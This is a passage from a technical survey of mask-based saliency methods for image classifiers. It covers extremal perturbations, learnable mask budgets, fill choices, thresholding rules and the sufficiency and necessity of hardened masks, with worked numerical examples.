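Here n is the number of pixels. They solve the problem separately for areas of 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80%, then take the smallest area at which the score for the kept pixels reaches the score for the original image. They call the resulting mask an extremal perturbation.

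Requiring the entries to add up to a·n does not make the mask hard, since a uniform mask with the value a everywhere has the right sum. Counting the pixels close to 1 would be stricter, but a smooth version of that count needs another tunable setting. Fong and colleagues instead sort the mask values from lowest to highest and compare them with a target list r_a, which consists of (1 − a)·n zeros followed by a·n ones:

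R_a(m) = ‖sort(m) − r_a‖²

For example, with five pixels and a = 0.4, the values of the mask (0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1, 0.2) add up to 2, exactly the permitted area. Sorted, they are (0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9), and the target is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1). The squared differences are 0.01, 0.04, 0.04, 0.16 and 0.01, so the loss is 0.26. Minimising the loss raises the 0.6 towards 1, because it is the second-largest value, and lowers both 0.2s towards 0. The same term therefore controls the area and pushes the values towards 0 or 1.

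The optimiser maximises K(m) − λR_a(m), starting with every pixel kept. The weight λ begins at 300 and doubles after one third and again after two thirds of the 1,600 steps. Fong and colleagues make λ as large as the numerical procedure tolerates, and expect it to have little influence on the resulting mask once the area is nearly exact. It is not meant to express a preference, unlike the weights in the preservation game. A large λ does make it harder for the search to swap a kept pixel for a hidden one, because the hidden pixel's mask value has to rise against the pull towards 0 until it exceeds that of a pixel the loss is holding near 1.

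The method also builds smoothness into the mask instead of penalising roughness. The optimiser adjusts an auxiliary mask m̄ on a coarse grid, and a smoothing operation turns it into the mask m that the composite uses. Ordinary smoothing replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, which lowers isolated peaks. With weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the row (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) becomes (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0), and the pixel that should be fully kept is half hidden. Fong and colleagues use a max-convolution instead:

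m(u) = max over v of k(u − v) · m̄(v)

The kernel k equals 1 at its centre and falls off with distance. With kernel values of 0.5, 1 and 0.5, the same row becomes (0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0), so the peak stays at 1.

The smoothed value at u is never lower than the auxiliary value m̄(u), because the maximum includes the case v = u, where the candidate is k(0) · m̄(u) = m̄(u). An auxiliary value of 1 therefore stays at 1. If k changes by at most C from one pixel to the next, so does each candidate k(u − v) · m̄(v), because m̄(v) is at most 1. Their maximum then also changes by at most C, so the mask is no steeper than the kernel.

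A true maximum passes its gradient only to the location with the largest value. To spread the gradient, Fong and colleagues replace the maximum with an average that weights each value z by exp(z/T), with 1/T of about 20. For the two values 1 and 0.9, this smooth maximum is 0.988, so the guarantee that a 1 stays at 1 holds only approximately.

Because its steepness is limited, the mask also cannot be completely hard unless it keeps everything or nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that it takes ten pixels to fall from 1 to 0. A round region covering 20% of a 224 × 224 image has an outline of about 355 pixels, so its border would contain about 3,550 pixels with intermediate values, which is 7% of the image, or about a third of the area the mask is supposed to keep.

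### Whether a smaller mask could do as well

Fong and colleagues write that if the mask reported for an extremal perturbation has area a*, then every mask with a smaller area gives a lower score than the original image. This follows if the search finds the best mask at every smaller area, but gradient descent does not guarantee that it will.

A successful search is stronger evidence than a failed one. When the optimiser reaches the required score at 20%, the mask proves that this area can be enough with that fill. When it falls short at 10%, either no such mask exists or the optimiser missed it. The search tries only six areas, so a reported area of 20% doesn't rule out 12 or 15%. It also considers only smooth masks, although the conclusion as written covers all masks. A finely patterned mask might reach the score with less area by acting as an adversarial perturbation.

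Related searches can get stuck at local optima in practice. Qi and colleagues ran Fong and Vedaldi's method and their own on the same loss at 28 × 28, with three settings of the weights. Qi and colleagues' method reached a lower total loss each time (0.224 against 0.335 in one setting), so the other method, which uses the ordinary gradient, had stopped at masks that were not the best available. They report that their own search sometimes stops at a local optimum too.

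Shitole and colleagues found their small sufficient regions with a beam search, which builds sets of patches one patch at a time and keeps the most promising sets. Ten patches chosen this way were enough for 80% of images, but ten chosen with maps from I-GOS or Grad-CAM were enough for only about 50%. So for many images, the optimised map missed a small sufficient region. The comparison is indirect, because I-GOS optimises for destruction and Shitole and colleagues did not test extremal perturbations. Even so, the area of an extremal perturbation is better read as an upper limit on what the classifier needs than as the exact amount.

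### A learnable budget instead of a fixed area

SEAMS, the method of Trędowicz and colleagues, uses neither a coarse grid nor total variation. It gives every pixel i an unrestricted number ℓᵢ, called a logit, and converts the logits into a mask in three steps:

uᵢ = log(1 + exp(ℓᵢ))

ūᵢ = α · uᵢ / mean(u)

mᵢ = ūᵢ, cut off at 1

The first function, the softplus, turns any number into a positive one. Dividing by the mean and multiplying by α, a budget between 0 and 1, makes the values average exactly α before the cut-off. The optimiser learns α, which starts at 0.25, together with the logits. The loss adds 2α to the squared difference between the outputs for the original image and the composite.

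Because of the division, the pixels compete. With four pixels and α = 0.5, the values before the cut-off always add up to 2:

| Logits | Values before the cut-off | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |
| 2, 0, 0, 0 | 1.01, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 2, 2, −2, −2 | 0.94, 0.94, 0.06, 0.06 | 0.94, 0.94, 0.06, 0.06 |
| 4, 4, −4, −4 | 0.996, 0.996, 0.004, 0.004 | 0.996, 0.996, 0.004, 0.004 |

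In the second row, only the first logit has changed, but the other three pixels have dropped from 0.50 to 0.33. Anything above 1 is wasted. If showing more of the second pixel would help, the gradient lowers the first logit, because that reduces the mean and frees budget for the other pixels.

This can drive mask values to 0 or 1. Suppose the four pixels contribute 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 to the score when fully visible, and proportionally less when faded. The uniform mask then gives a score of 0.50, while the mask (1, 1, 0, 0) gives 0.80 for the same budget. Moving budget from a pixel that contributes less to one that contributes more always raises the score, until the first pixel's mask value reaches 0 or the second's reaches 1.

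The argument depends on each pixel contributing in proportion to its mask value. If a pixel at 0.5 supplied 90% of its full contribution, the uniform mask would give 0.90 and beat the hard one. Trędowicz and colleagues attribute their nearly binary masks to the competition for the budget, and they need no explicit binarisation penalty or random gates. But competition alone cannot guarantee such masks for every classifier and every fill.

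The loss also penalizes the budget α heavily. If the target is a class probability, lowering α by 0.01 reduces the loss by 0.02, which is more than the squared error from a probability that is 0.14 too low, so small masks are expected. With a vision transformer, the final budget for this target averaged 0.017 over ten images, or about 850 pixels.

SEAMS has one free number per pixel, which would seem to leave it open to adversarial patterns. It guards against them with much stronger jitter. At each of 2,000 steps, the program makes four composites and changes them at random before passing them to the classifier. It crops them to between a quarter and all of their area, rotates them by up to 25 degrees, and may flip them, blur them or alter their colours. A pattern that works only at exact pixel positions is unlikely to survive these changes.

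### What shows through a half-hidden pixel

How much evidence a pixel carries at a mask value of 0.5 depends on the fill. The simplest fill is a constant colour, usually grey or the average of the training images. With a grey fill of 128, stripes of brightness 200 and 100 become 164 and 114 at a mask value of 0.5. They keep their shape but lose half their contrast, so a classifier that tolerates low contrast may still recognise them. At a value of 0 the stripes are gone, but the edge of the grey patch can itself be a conspicuous feature.

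With noise as the fill, a mask value of 0.5 leaves the same half-contrast stripes, overlaid with noise at half its original strength. Noise also has fine texture everywhere, and Fong and Vedaldi found that noise and constant fills produced artefacts more easily than blur did. Dabkowski and Gal choose the fill at random for each composite. They use a blurred copy of the image with probability one half, and otherwise a random colour with added noise. The mask therefore cannot adapt to a particular background, and a half-hidden pixel looks different from one composite to the next.

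A soft mask can apply blur in two ways, and papers do not always distinguish them. Dabkowski and Gal, and Qi and colleagues, mix the original with a fixed blurred copy. Fong and colleagues let the mask set the strength of the blur at each pixel, with a standard deviation of σ_max · (1 − m), so a mask value of 0.5 gives a milder blur than a value of 0. Fong and Vedaldi had used the same idea with a maximum standard deviation of 10 pixels. Their printed formula has m where one would expect 1 − m, so it blurs most where their other two fills keep the original. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey of methods that remove parts of the input, repeats the formula as printed.

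The two kinds of blur affect detail differently. A Gaussian blur with standard deviation σ multiplies the contrast of a sine wave by exp(−2π²σ²/p²), where p is the length of one light-dark cycle in pixels. The table shows the share of contrast remaining when the mask is 0.5 over a wide area and the maximum blur is 10 pixels.

| Length of one cycle | Constant fill | Mixture with a blurred copy | Milder blur |
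|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 40 pixels | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| 100 pixels | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Fine texture such as fur keeps half its contrast in the mixture but almost disappears under the milder blur. Both leave large shapes almost unchanged. Under the milder blur, a pixel with a mask value of 0.5 is nearly hidden from a classifier that relies on texture but almost fully visible to one that relies on overall shape.

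Large shapes also survive a mask value of 0. At the full blur of 10 pixels, a pattern that repeats every 100 pixels keeps 82% of its contrast. Dabkowski and Gal had warned that blur removes little evidence from scenes such as seashores and mountains. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) confirms the problem by showing that, after a blur of this strength over the entire image, the probability of the target class stayed above 0.001, the probability of a random guess among ImageNet's 1,000 labels. In a sufficiency test, the blurred pixels then add evidence for the class, and the region that passes may be too small to pass without them. Qi and colleagues used a stronger blur because the blur in earlier evaluations did not always reduce the classifier's confidence to zero.

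A randomly chosen training image is another possible fill. It has the texture and colours of a real photograph, but it also contains its own objects. Where the mask value is 0.5, the composite resembles a double exposure. If a dog is blended with a kitchen, the classifier may respond to either picture, so the score depends on which image was drawn. The score has to be averaged over many draws before it reflects the dog.

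Inpainting networks, which fill a gap with plausible content generated from the surrounding pixels, avoid the double exposure. But they need each pixel marked as either missing or present, so a mask value of 0.5 has no clear meaning. When Chang and colleagues thresholded a soft mask before each infill, the results depended heavily on the threshold. Their own method instead learns a probability of keeping each pixel and draws hard masks from these probabilities, so that every composite has a definite gap.

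Chang and colleagues compared fills by cropping each image to the box around the marked region, enlarging the crop and running the classifier on it. This test needs no fill, so it does not favour the one used in training. The score is the logarithm of the crop's area minus the logarithm of the class probability, and lower is better. Over the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, it was 0.84 with the average colour, 0.77 with blur, 0.73 with noise and −0.02 with the best inpainting network. The same network was the worst fill for locating the whole object, with an error rate of 57.0% against 51.6% for blur. Chang and colleagues expected a poor match with boxes drawn by people, because the masks mark only small parts of an object. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) also reports no major gain in localisation from learned infills.

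A realistic infill can also restore the evidence the mask removed, as when the generator drew a new smile on the faces used by Bharti and colleagues. The risk is greatest when the hidden pixels are scattered, because the network can infer the hidden content from the visible pixels between them.

SEAMS mixes the original image with a distorted copy and a strongly blurred copy. The distorted copy is rotated by any angle, swirled and recoloured, with some rectangles cut out. At a pixel with mask value m, the original has weight m, the distorted copy has weight min(1 − m, α), and the blurred copy gets the rest. The distorted copy is meant to stop the mask from relying on colours and textures that would show through the blur.

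The distorted copy's weight, however, depends on the budget. At the start, when α is 0.25, a pixel with a mask value of 0.5 is 50% original, 25% distorted copy and 25% blur. Once α has fallen to 0.02, a pixel with the same mask value is 50% original, 2% distorted copy and 48% blur, and a fully hidden pixel is 98% blur. For small masks, the mixture is then almost the ordinary one of the original and a blurred copy. The kept probability falls when Trędowicz and colleagues replace the blurred background with grey.

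## Rules that turn a soft mask into a hard one

Most of the masks described so far still contain intermediate values when the optimiser stops, and the usual hardening rules disagree about which pixels to keep even on a tiny mask. Take ten pixels with the values

0.9, 0.8, 0.55, 0.45, 0.45, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05, 0

They add up to 3.8, so their mean is 0.38.

### Rules that use only the mask's values

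A fixed threshold keeps every pixel whose value is at least some number t. With t = 0.5, it keeps three of the ten pixels. This threshold rounds each value to 0 or 1, so no other hard mask has a smaller total difference from the soft one. However, a fixed threshold does not control the region's size. If no value in a mask exceeds 0.4, the region is empty at t = 0.5.

Many programs first rescale the mask so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. In the example, this divides every value by 0.9. The two pixels at 0.45 rise to exactly 0.5, so the same threshold now keeps five pixels instead of three. A reported threshold of 0.5 therefore means little without knowing whether the mask was rescaled. The classifiers in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) train with the threshold in place and learn different output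 values for different thresholds, so the number has no fixed meaning for them either.

A top-k cut fixes the size of the mask instead. A fixed-area cut does the same, with k set to a percentage of the image. Both let us compare methods at equal size, but any single k is arbitrary. Partly for this reason, Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues prefer the insertion AUC in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022).

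The soft area of the ten-pixel mask is 3.8, so four pixels would be a natural size for the hard version. But the fourth and fifth pixels are tied at 0.45, and the program has to pick one by its position or at random. Ties are common in real masks because many methods clip values at 0 and 1.

A top-k cut can also keep far more pixels than the mask marks. Trędowicz and colleagues test SEAMS by keeping the top 10% of pixels, about 5,000 in a 224 × 224 image, although its budget for a class probability can shrink to the equivalent of about 850. Most of the kept pixels then have values near 0, and little in the optimisation pushes those values into a useful order. On 100 images, the average class probability with the top 10% kept was 79.6% after 50 optimisation steps but only 73.1% after 500. They attribute the fall to the longer run's sparser masks, which rank fewer pixels.

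Another rule sets the threshold at a multiple of the mask's mean. With a multiple of 1, the threshold for the ten pixels is 0.38, and five pixels pass. This rule never returns an empty region, and it returns the whole image only if all values are equal. But the threshold falls as the marked region shrinks. If 2% of the pixels are at 1 and nearly all the others are at 0, the mean is about 0.02, so the region includes almost the entire soft border. If 90% of the pixels are at 1, the threshold is about 0.9 and the region excludes most of the border.

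Another rule keeps a share of the mask's total mass, adding pixels from the highest value down until their values reach, say, 95% of the sum. In the example the target is 3.61. Six pixels reach 3.45 and seven reach 3.65, so the rule keeps seven. *REVEX* (Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues, 2024), a framework for explaining video classifiers, lists this rule as a way to simplify a displayed explanation, alongside keeping regions above a minimum value and keeping a fixed number of top regions. The 95% refers only to the mask's values, so those seven pixels may carry all of the evidence for the label or very little of it.

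### One nested family of regions

Except when pixels tie, all of these rules choose from the same small set of regions. A pixel that passes a threshold also passes every lower one, so the region for a high threshold always lies inside the region for a low one. The mean and mass rules calculate which threshold to use. A top-k rule takes pixels in order of mask value, so it can produce a different region only by keeping some tied pixels and dropping others.

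Ten pixels have 1,024 subsets. If the fourth and fifth highest mask values are tied, thresholds can produce only ten of these subsets, counting the empty set, and none with exactly four pixels. Top-k cuts can produce eleven if the tied pixels have a fixed order. For a 224 × 224 image, the two rules can produce at most 50,177 of the 2⁵⁰¹⁷⁶ possible regions, and no choice of threshold or k will find a good region outside that set.

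For example, suppose the ten pixels show two dogs. The left dog consists of the pixels with values 0.9 and 0.3 and one of the two with value 0.45. The right dog consists of the pixels with values 0.8 and 0.55 and the other 0.45 pixel. The remaining four pixels are background. Suppose also that the classifier outputs "dog" exactly when all three pixels of at least one dog are visible.

| Region | Pixels | Sufficient? | Necessary? |
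|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.5 | 3 | no | yes |
| Top 4, tie broken towards the left dog | 4 | no | yes |
| Top 4, tie broken towards the right dog | 4 | yes | yes |
| Threshold at the mean | 5 | yes | yes |
| 95% of the mass | 7 | yes | yes |
| Right dog alone | 3 | yes | no |

The right dog alone is a sufficient region of three pixels. No threshold or top-k cut can return it, because a pixel of the left dog, at 0.9, ranks above all three. The only three-pixel region these cuts can return contains one pixel of the left dog and two of the right, and it isn't sufficient. Whether the top four pixels are sufficient depends on how the program breaks the tie for fourth place.

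Fong and colleagues avoid the restriction by optimising a separate mask for each area, but hardening any one of those masks brings it back.

### Rules that run the classifier

None of the rules so far uses the classifier, so none can determine whether a region is sufficient or necessary. The simplest rule that can do so is to test the regions one by one in ranked order. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, build this test into a tool called ReX. ReX first ranks the pixels by hiding combinations of rectangles and subdividing the ones that matter. It then starts from a fully masked image and restores pixels in ranked order, running the classifier after each addition, until the original label returns.

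The restored pixels are sufficient for the label with the fill that ReX used. They may not be a minimal set, because a highly ranked pixel stays in even if it turns out to be useless. In the two-dogs example, the procedure stops at four or five pixels, depending on how it breaks the tie, although three would be sufficient. Chockler and colleagues report that ReX's regions average between 3 and 5% of the image. They applied the same extraction step to the maps of every other tool in their comparison, because none of those tools computes minimal sufficient regions. The step works equally well on an optimised soft mask.

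Restoring the label is a weak condition. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), which uses ReX to compare classifiers, notes that the model's confidence in regions that restore the label is sometimes very low. Among 1,000 labels, "dog" can come first with a probability of 0.2. If the original probability was 0.95, the region is far from ε-sufficient, as defined in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, for a tolerance such as 0.05. The remedy is to stop when the score is close enough to the original, rather than when the label is restored.

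For necessity, one hides pixels from the top of the ranking until the prediction disappears. With the two dogs, hiding the pixels at 0.9 and 0.8 is enough, because each dog then lacks one. The same mask therefore gives a region of two pixels for necessity and four or five for sufficiency. A stricter rule continues until a region passes both tests. Kelly and Chockler call a region a complete explanation if it passes both and no smaller region inside it does. In the example, the top four pixels meet this definition if the tie goes to the right dog. The five pixels above the mean do not, because the left dog's pixel at 0.45 can be dropped.

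Testing every region on the list can take 50,176 runs of the classifier for one 224 × 224 image. Binary search would take only about 16, but it is safe only if adding pixels never undoes sufficiency. The ladybug example breaks this condition, because the classifier's label changes to "eft" when a few more of the ladybug's pixels appear. For the same reason, a user who lowers the threshold slightly to be safe may lose the label that the smaller region preserved.

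Testing the classifier at successive cuts of the ranking still yields only nested regions. Chockler and colleagues show a bus partly hidden by a person, with two explanations from a single ranking. One contains the front tyre and a small piece of the rear tyre, and the other contains the rear tyre without the front one. Neither lies inside the other, so at most one of them can come from cutting the ranking. Finding the other requires a further search of the map.

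### Segments and boxes

A region cut from a pixel mask is often ragged. One remedy is to divide the image into segments (either grid squares or superpixels), average the mask within each, and keep or drop whole segments. In the two-dogs example, with each dog as one segment, the averages are 0.60 for the right dog, 0.55 for the left and 0.09 for the background. Keeping only the top segment leaves the right dog alone, the three-pixel region that no threshold on the original mask could select.

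Averaging replaces the original ranking with a new one, so it also gives a nested family of regions, though usually a much smaller family. Whether it contains better regions depends on the segments. If 20 decisive pixels at 1 share a segment with 980 pixels at 0, the average is 0.02 and the segment will probably be dropped. When Gaya-Morey and colleagues extended the segments of a video's first frame to later frames by following the motion, a person who was not in the first frame ended up inside one large segment.

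A bounding box simplifies the outline further by replacing the thresholded mask with the tightest rectangle around it. The box contains every pixel that passed the threshold and many that did not, so it need not belong to the nested family, and the added pixels can change the prediction. A single stray pixel in a corner can stretch the box across the image. Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, guard against this by thresholding at the mean and boxing only the largest connected piece. In a photograph of two separate dogs, however, keeping only the largest piece discards one dog, and the region is no longer necessary for the prediction because the other dog remains when the region is removed.

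Fong and Vedaldi rescaled each map, thresholded it at steps of 0.1, drew a box around each result, blurred the image inside the box and ran the classifier on it. For each map, they then looked for the smallest box that achieved 80, 90, 95 or 99% of the drop in score caused by blurring the entire image. Their learned masks gave the smallest boxes on average at all four levels. This procedure tests the necessity of the box rather than of the thresholded region inside it.

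### Dabkowski and Gal's saliency metric

Dabkowski and Gal devised the crop test that Chang and colleagues later used to compare fills. If the tightest box around the salient region covers a fraction a of the image, and the classifier gives the class a probability p on the enlarged crop, the score is

s(a, p) = log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p)

Lower scores are better. A box covering a quarter of the image with p = 0.8 scores −1.39 + 0.22 = −1.16. The floor of 0.05 prevents ever lower scores for very small boxes. The crop has no mask over it, so an adversarial pattern in the mask cannot influence the probability.

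Under this formula, halving the area improves the score by as much as doubling the probability. A box covering half the image with p = 0.9 scores −0.59, and so does a box covering a quarter of the image with p = 0.45. A crop can therefore score well without preserving the prediction.

Dabkowski and Gal's results with GoogLeNet show how much the area can matter. The whole image scores 1.366 on average, and a centred box covering half of it scores 0.645. Halving the area accounts for 0.693 of this 0.721 improvement. Their masks score 0.318, close to the 0.284 of boxes drawn by people. In Phang and colleagues' experiments, with a different classifier and different images, a centred box covering half the image scored −0.09, better than most of their trained masking models. A box that is the same for every photograph explains nothing about any of them, so the metric is more useful for comparing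 regions of similar size.

### Thresholds chosen to match object boxes

One can choose a threshold by trying many on held-out images and keeping the one that works best. The chosen threshold is good on average for the criterion used in the search, which in this literature is often agreement with boxes that people have drawn around objects.

Fong and Vedaldi turned maps into boxes for about 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They tuned a value threshold, a share of the mass and a multiple of the mean separately for each type of map. A box counted as an error if the area it shared with the annotated box was less than half the total area the two covered. The table gives the best setting for four types of map, with the error rate in brackets.

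| Map | Value threshold | Share of mass | Multiple of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mask | 0.10 (44.0%) | 95% (43.1%) | 0.5 (43.2%) |
| Gradient | 0.25 (46.0%) | 10% (43.9%) | 5 (41.7%) |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.05 (50.2%) | 30% (47.0%) | 4.5 (42.0%) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.30 (48.1%) | 70% (48.0%) | 1 (47.5%) |

The choice of rule changes how the methods rank. The learned mask ranks first of the four with a value threshold but third when the threshold is a multiple of the mean. For guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, changing only the rule changes the result by more than eight percentage points.

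The three best settings for the learned mask are all permissive and would keep eight, seven and seven pixels of the ten-pixel mask. This is probably because the learned masks often mark only part of an object, such as the face of the Pekinese, while the annotated box surrounds the whole dog. To match the box, the threshold has to include faint pixels that the optimiser had almost left out. Fong and Vedaldi did not expect such masks to do especially well at localisation.

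Sometimes the evidence lies outside the object. In a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", Fong and Vedaldi's mask highlights a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. When they perturbed each by hand, the spoon affected the score more. If the annotated box surrounds the jar, a localisation test counts the spoon as a mistake, although the mask correctly shows which object affects the classifier more.

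Dabkowski and Gal thresholded their masks at 0.5 and had an error rate of 36.9% with GoogLeNet. This is well below the rates for Fong and Vedaldi's masks, but it shows only that the boxes fit the objects better, which doesn't mean the regions are more faithful. Gaya-Morey and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the greatest overlap with annotated boxes in videos, and their overlap scores were still below 20%. Pixel average precision, which Phang and colleagues also report, combines the results for all thresholds, so there is no need to choose one, but it too compares the mask with human annotations.

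The same search could optimize for faithfulness if it minimized the sufficiency or necessity error of the hardened masks, but the classifier would have to run on every held-out image at every candidate threshold. The chosen threshold would only be best on average, so the classifier would also have to run on each new image to check whether that image's region passes.

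## Why a hardened mask can lose sufficiency or necessity

What hardening does to the score depends on how much evidence each pixel supplied while it was partly visible.

### How the score responds to a half-visible region

Suppose an image consists of separate regions and the score is a weighted sum of the evidence from each. Let wᵢ be the weight of region i, and let r(m) be the fraction of a region's evidence that reaches the score at mask value m, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. Hardening then lowers the kept score by

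Σ wᵢ r(mᵢ) over dropped regions − Σ wᵢ (1 − r(mᵢ)) over kept regions

The first sum is the evidence that disappears with the dropped regions. The second is what the kept regions gain by becoming fully visible. The removed score, which comes from the inverted mask, rises by

Σ wᵢ (1 − r(1 − mᵢ)) over dropped regions − Σ wᵢ r(1 − mᵢ) over kept regions

Let r(m) be the fraction of its evidence that a region supplies at mask value m. If r(m) = m, a region at 0.4 supplies 40% of its evidence, and the effects of rounding some regions up and others down can cancel. If the response saturates early, the same region may already supply all its evidence at 0.4. Rounding it down to 0 then loses all of that evidence, while rounding it up to 1 adds nothing.

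In an invented example, an image has four equal regions. A region with mask value m gives evidence r(m) = min(1, 2.5m), and the score F is the average over the regions. The optimiser maximises F(m) − λ · mean(m). Below 0.4, raising a region's mask value by 0.1 adds 0.25 to its evidence and 0.1λ to its area penalty, so it raises the objective whenever λ is below 2.5. Above 0.4, it adds only to the penalty. For any λ between 0 and 2.5, the optimiser therefore sets every mask value to 0.4, which gives a score of 1.

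| Mask | Area | Kept score | Removed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft mask, all values 0.4 | 0.40 | 1 | 1 |
| Threshold of 0.5 (nothing kept) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Threshold of 0.3 (everything kept) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Any two regions | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A threshold of 0.5 leaves an empty mask, and a threshold of 0.3 keeps the whole image. A top-k cut can keep two regions, which is close to the soft mask's area, but it has to pick them arbitrarily, and the score halves. The soft mask was never necessary, despite its high kept score, because its complement shows every region at 0.6 and also scores 1.

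Necessity can be lost when a region must instead be mostly visible before it gives any evidence. Let r(m) = max(0, 2.5m − 1.5), so that a region gives no evidence until it is more than 60% visible. The deletion game, which minimises F(1 − m) + λ · mean(m), again sets every mask value to 0.4 for λ between 0 and 2.5. Each region is then 60% visible in the inverted image, and the removed score is 0. Thresholding the mask at 0.5 sets every value to 0, so nothing is deleted and the removed score returns to 1.

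The kind of response depends on the fill and on what the classifier relies on. When the mask sets the strength of a blur, a classifier that needs fine texture responds late, once little blur remains, and one that needs only large shapes responds early, while the image is still blurred.

In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020), Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues faded photographs in from grey and recorded the visibility at which the raw score for the labelled class had made most of its total change. In three ImageNet networks, this happened early in the fade.

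| Share of the total change | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.280 | 0.382 | 0.489 |
| 95% | 0.355 | 0.464 | 0.602 |
| 99% | 0.493 | 0.606 | 0.759 |

The value of 0.4 in the four-region example is thus close to what ResNet-50 needs on average. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) reports a similar effect in an Inception network. For 30 photographs, the activations of its deepest Inception layer barely changed once the scaling factor on the image passed 0.6. Both experiments fade the whole picture evenly, whereas a mask usually leaves some regions bright and others hidden, so the numbers may not apply to a single region. Miglani and colleagues add that the softmax can saturate the output further, which matters for masks optimised on probabilities.

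### What a necessity term changes

Suppose the optimiser maximises F(m) − F(1 − m) − λ · mean(m) for the same four regions and the early response. At a mask value of 0.4, a region contributes as much evidence to the inverted image as to the kept one, so the two scores cancel and only the area penalty remains, giving −0.4λ. At 1, the region contributes 1 − λ, which is larger than −0.4λ whenever λ is below 5/3. All four values therefore go to 1, and every threshold gives the same mask, which covers the whole image. This is the right answer here because the evidence is spread equally over the image.

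A necessity term can therefore penalise half-visible regions, which a sufficiency term alone rewards. The protection has gaps even in this example:

- With λ between 5/3 and 2.5, area is so expensive that 0.4 is again the best value.
- If the area is fixed at 40%, the uniform mask wins as well. It scores 0, while one region at 1, another at 0.6 and two at 0 score −0.25. A further term has to push the values apart, as the area loss of Fong and colleagues does.
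- Gradient ascent from 0.5 also ends at 0.4. Between 0.4 and 0.6 both scores are stuck at 1, so only the area penalty has a slope, and it points down. Starting with everything kept avoids this trap.

The example is also much simpler than a real network. Its regions contribute separately, while a real classifier may need two regions together or treat one as a substitute for another. A network also need not saturate. If r(m) = m, the sufficiency objective alone gives values of 0 or 1, except for a tie at λ = 1. How often half-visible regions cause a loss in practice could be measured by thresholding each mask at several levels and rerunning the classifier, as *What You See is What You Classify* (2022) does with nine levels.

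### Blending pixels and sampling masks

A mask value of 0.4 can mean that a pixel is 40% visible, or that it is fully visible 40% of the time. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, gives a formula for each interpretation. Fong and Vedaldi's method uses the first and blends pixels, while RISE uses the second and samples random masks. RISE keeps the sampling probabilities fixed, but an optimiser can also adjust them.

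With a fixed fill, the average of all the randomly masked images equals the blended image. Blending therefore gives the classifier's score for the average image, while sampling gives the average of its scores. The two agree when every mask value is 0 or 1 but can differ widely otherwise. In the four-region example with the early response, the blended score at a mask value of 0.4 is 1. The sampled score is 0.4, because each region is fully visible in 40% of the draws and absent from the rest.

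The sampled score has a useful mathematical form. Let pᵢ be the probability of keeping pixel i, independently of the others, and let G(p) be the expected score. Dughmi (2009), in the survey *Submodular Functions*, describes this average as the multilinear extension of a function defined on sets. If all the other probabilities stay fixed, then

G(p) = pᵢ · A + (1 − pᵢ) · B

where A is the expected score with pixel i visible and B is the expected score with it hidden. Neither depends on pᵢ, so G is linear in pᵢ. An area penalty of λ times the sum of the probabilities is linear in pᵢ too. A straight line reaches its highest point at an end, so one can move pᵢ to either 0 or 1 without lowering the objective. Doing this for each pixel in turn produces a hard mask that is at least as good as the probabilities it came from. Some hard mask is therefore optimal, whatever the network. A term for the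 score with the region hidden does not change this, because that score is also a function of the set.

For the four regions, the sampled objective is (1 − λ) · mean(p). Maximizing it keeps every region when λ is below 1 and none when λ is above 1, and these are also the best hard masks. With blending, a mask of 0.4 in every region has a value of 1 − 0.4λ, which no hard mask can match.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) prove a more general version in *Unsupervised Learning for Combinatorial Optimization with Principled Objective Relaxation*. Rounding the entries one at a time never raises a cost that is concave (or linear) in each entry. The guarantee does not cover a blended preservation game in which the response rises early and then saturates, because this makes the cost convex instead of concave.

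The guarantee also belongs to a particular kind of rounding, which recalculates the objective after every decision. Thresholding does not do this. Suppose that either of two dogs gives a score of 1 and that each costs 0.5 in area. From equal starting values, gradient ascent on the sampled objective stops at probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, where the expected score is 0.75 and the objective is 0.25. A threshold of 0.5 keeps both dogs, and a slightly higher one keeps neither. Both masks have an objective of 0. Rounding one at a time fixes the left dog at 1, finds that the right dog now adds only cost, and drops it, which gives 0.5. (A small imbalance between the dogs would also have moved the optimiser off this point.)

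Wang and colleagues tested how much the choice of relaxation matters on a different problem, finding the largest group of mutually connected nodes in a graph. They compared two costs that had the same value for every hard solution but differed at intermediate values. One was linear in each entry, and the other oscillated between 0 and 1. After rounding the entries one at a time in both cases, they found that the average ratio to the best possible answer on graphs from Twitter was 0.926 for the linear cost and 0.768 for the oscillating one. On synthetic graphs, the ratios were 0.787 and 0.702.

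The details of a masking loss can break the linearity. A penalty on squared differences between neighbouring probabilities is curved, so it can favour intermediate values. Computing the error from the average score can also hide errors in individual draws. In the brain scans, an empty image scored about 0.64. If hiding a region gives a score of 0.34 in half of the draws and 0.94 in the other half, the average is 0.64. The loss then indicates perfect necessity, although every draw is off by about 0.3. Averaging the errors of individual draws avoids this.

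### Budgets, local optima and noise

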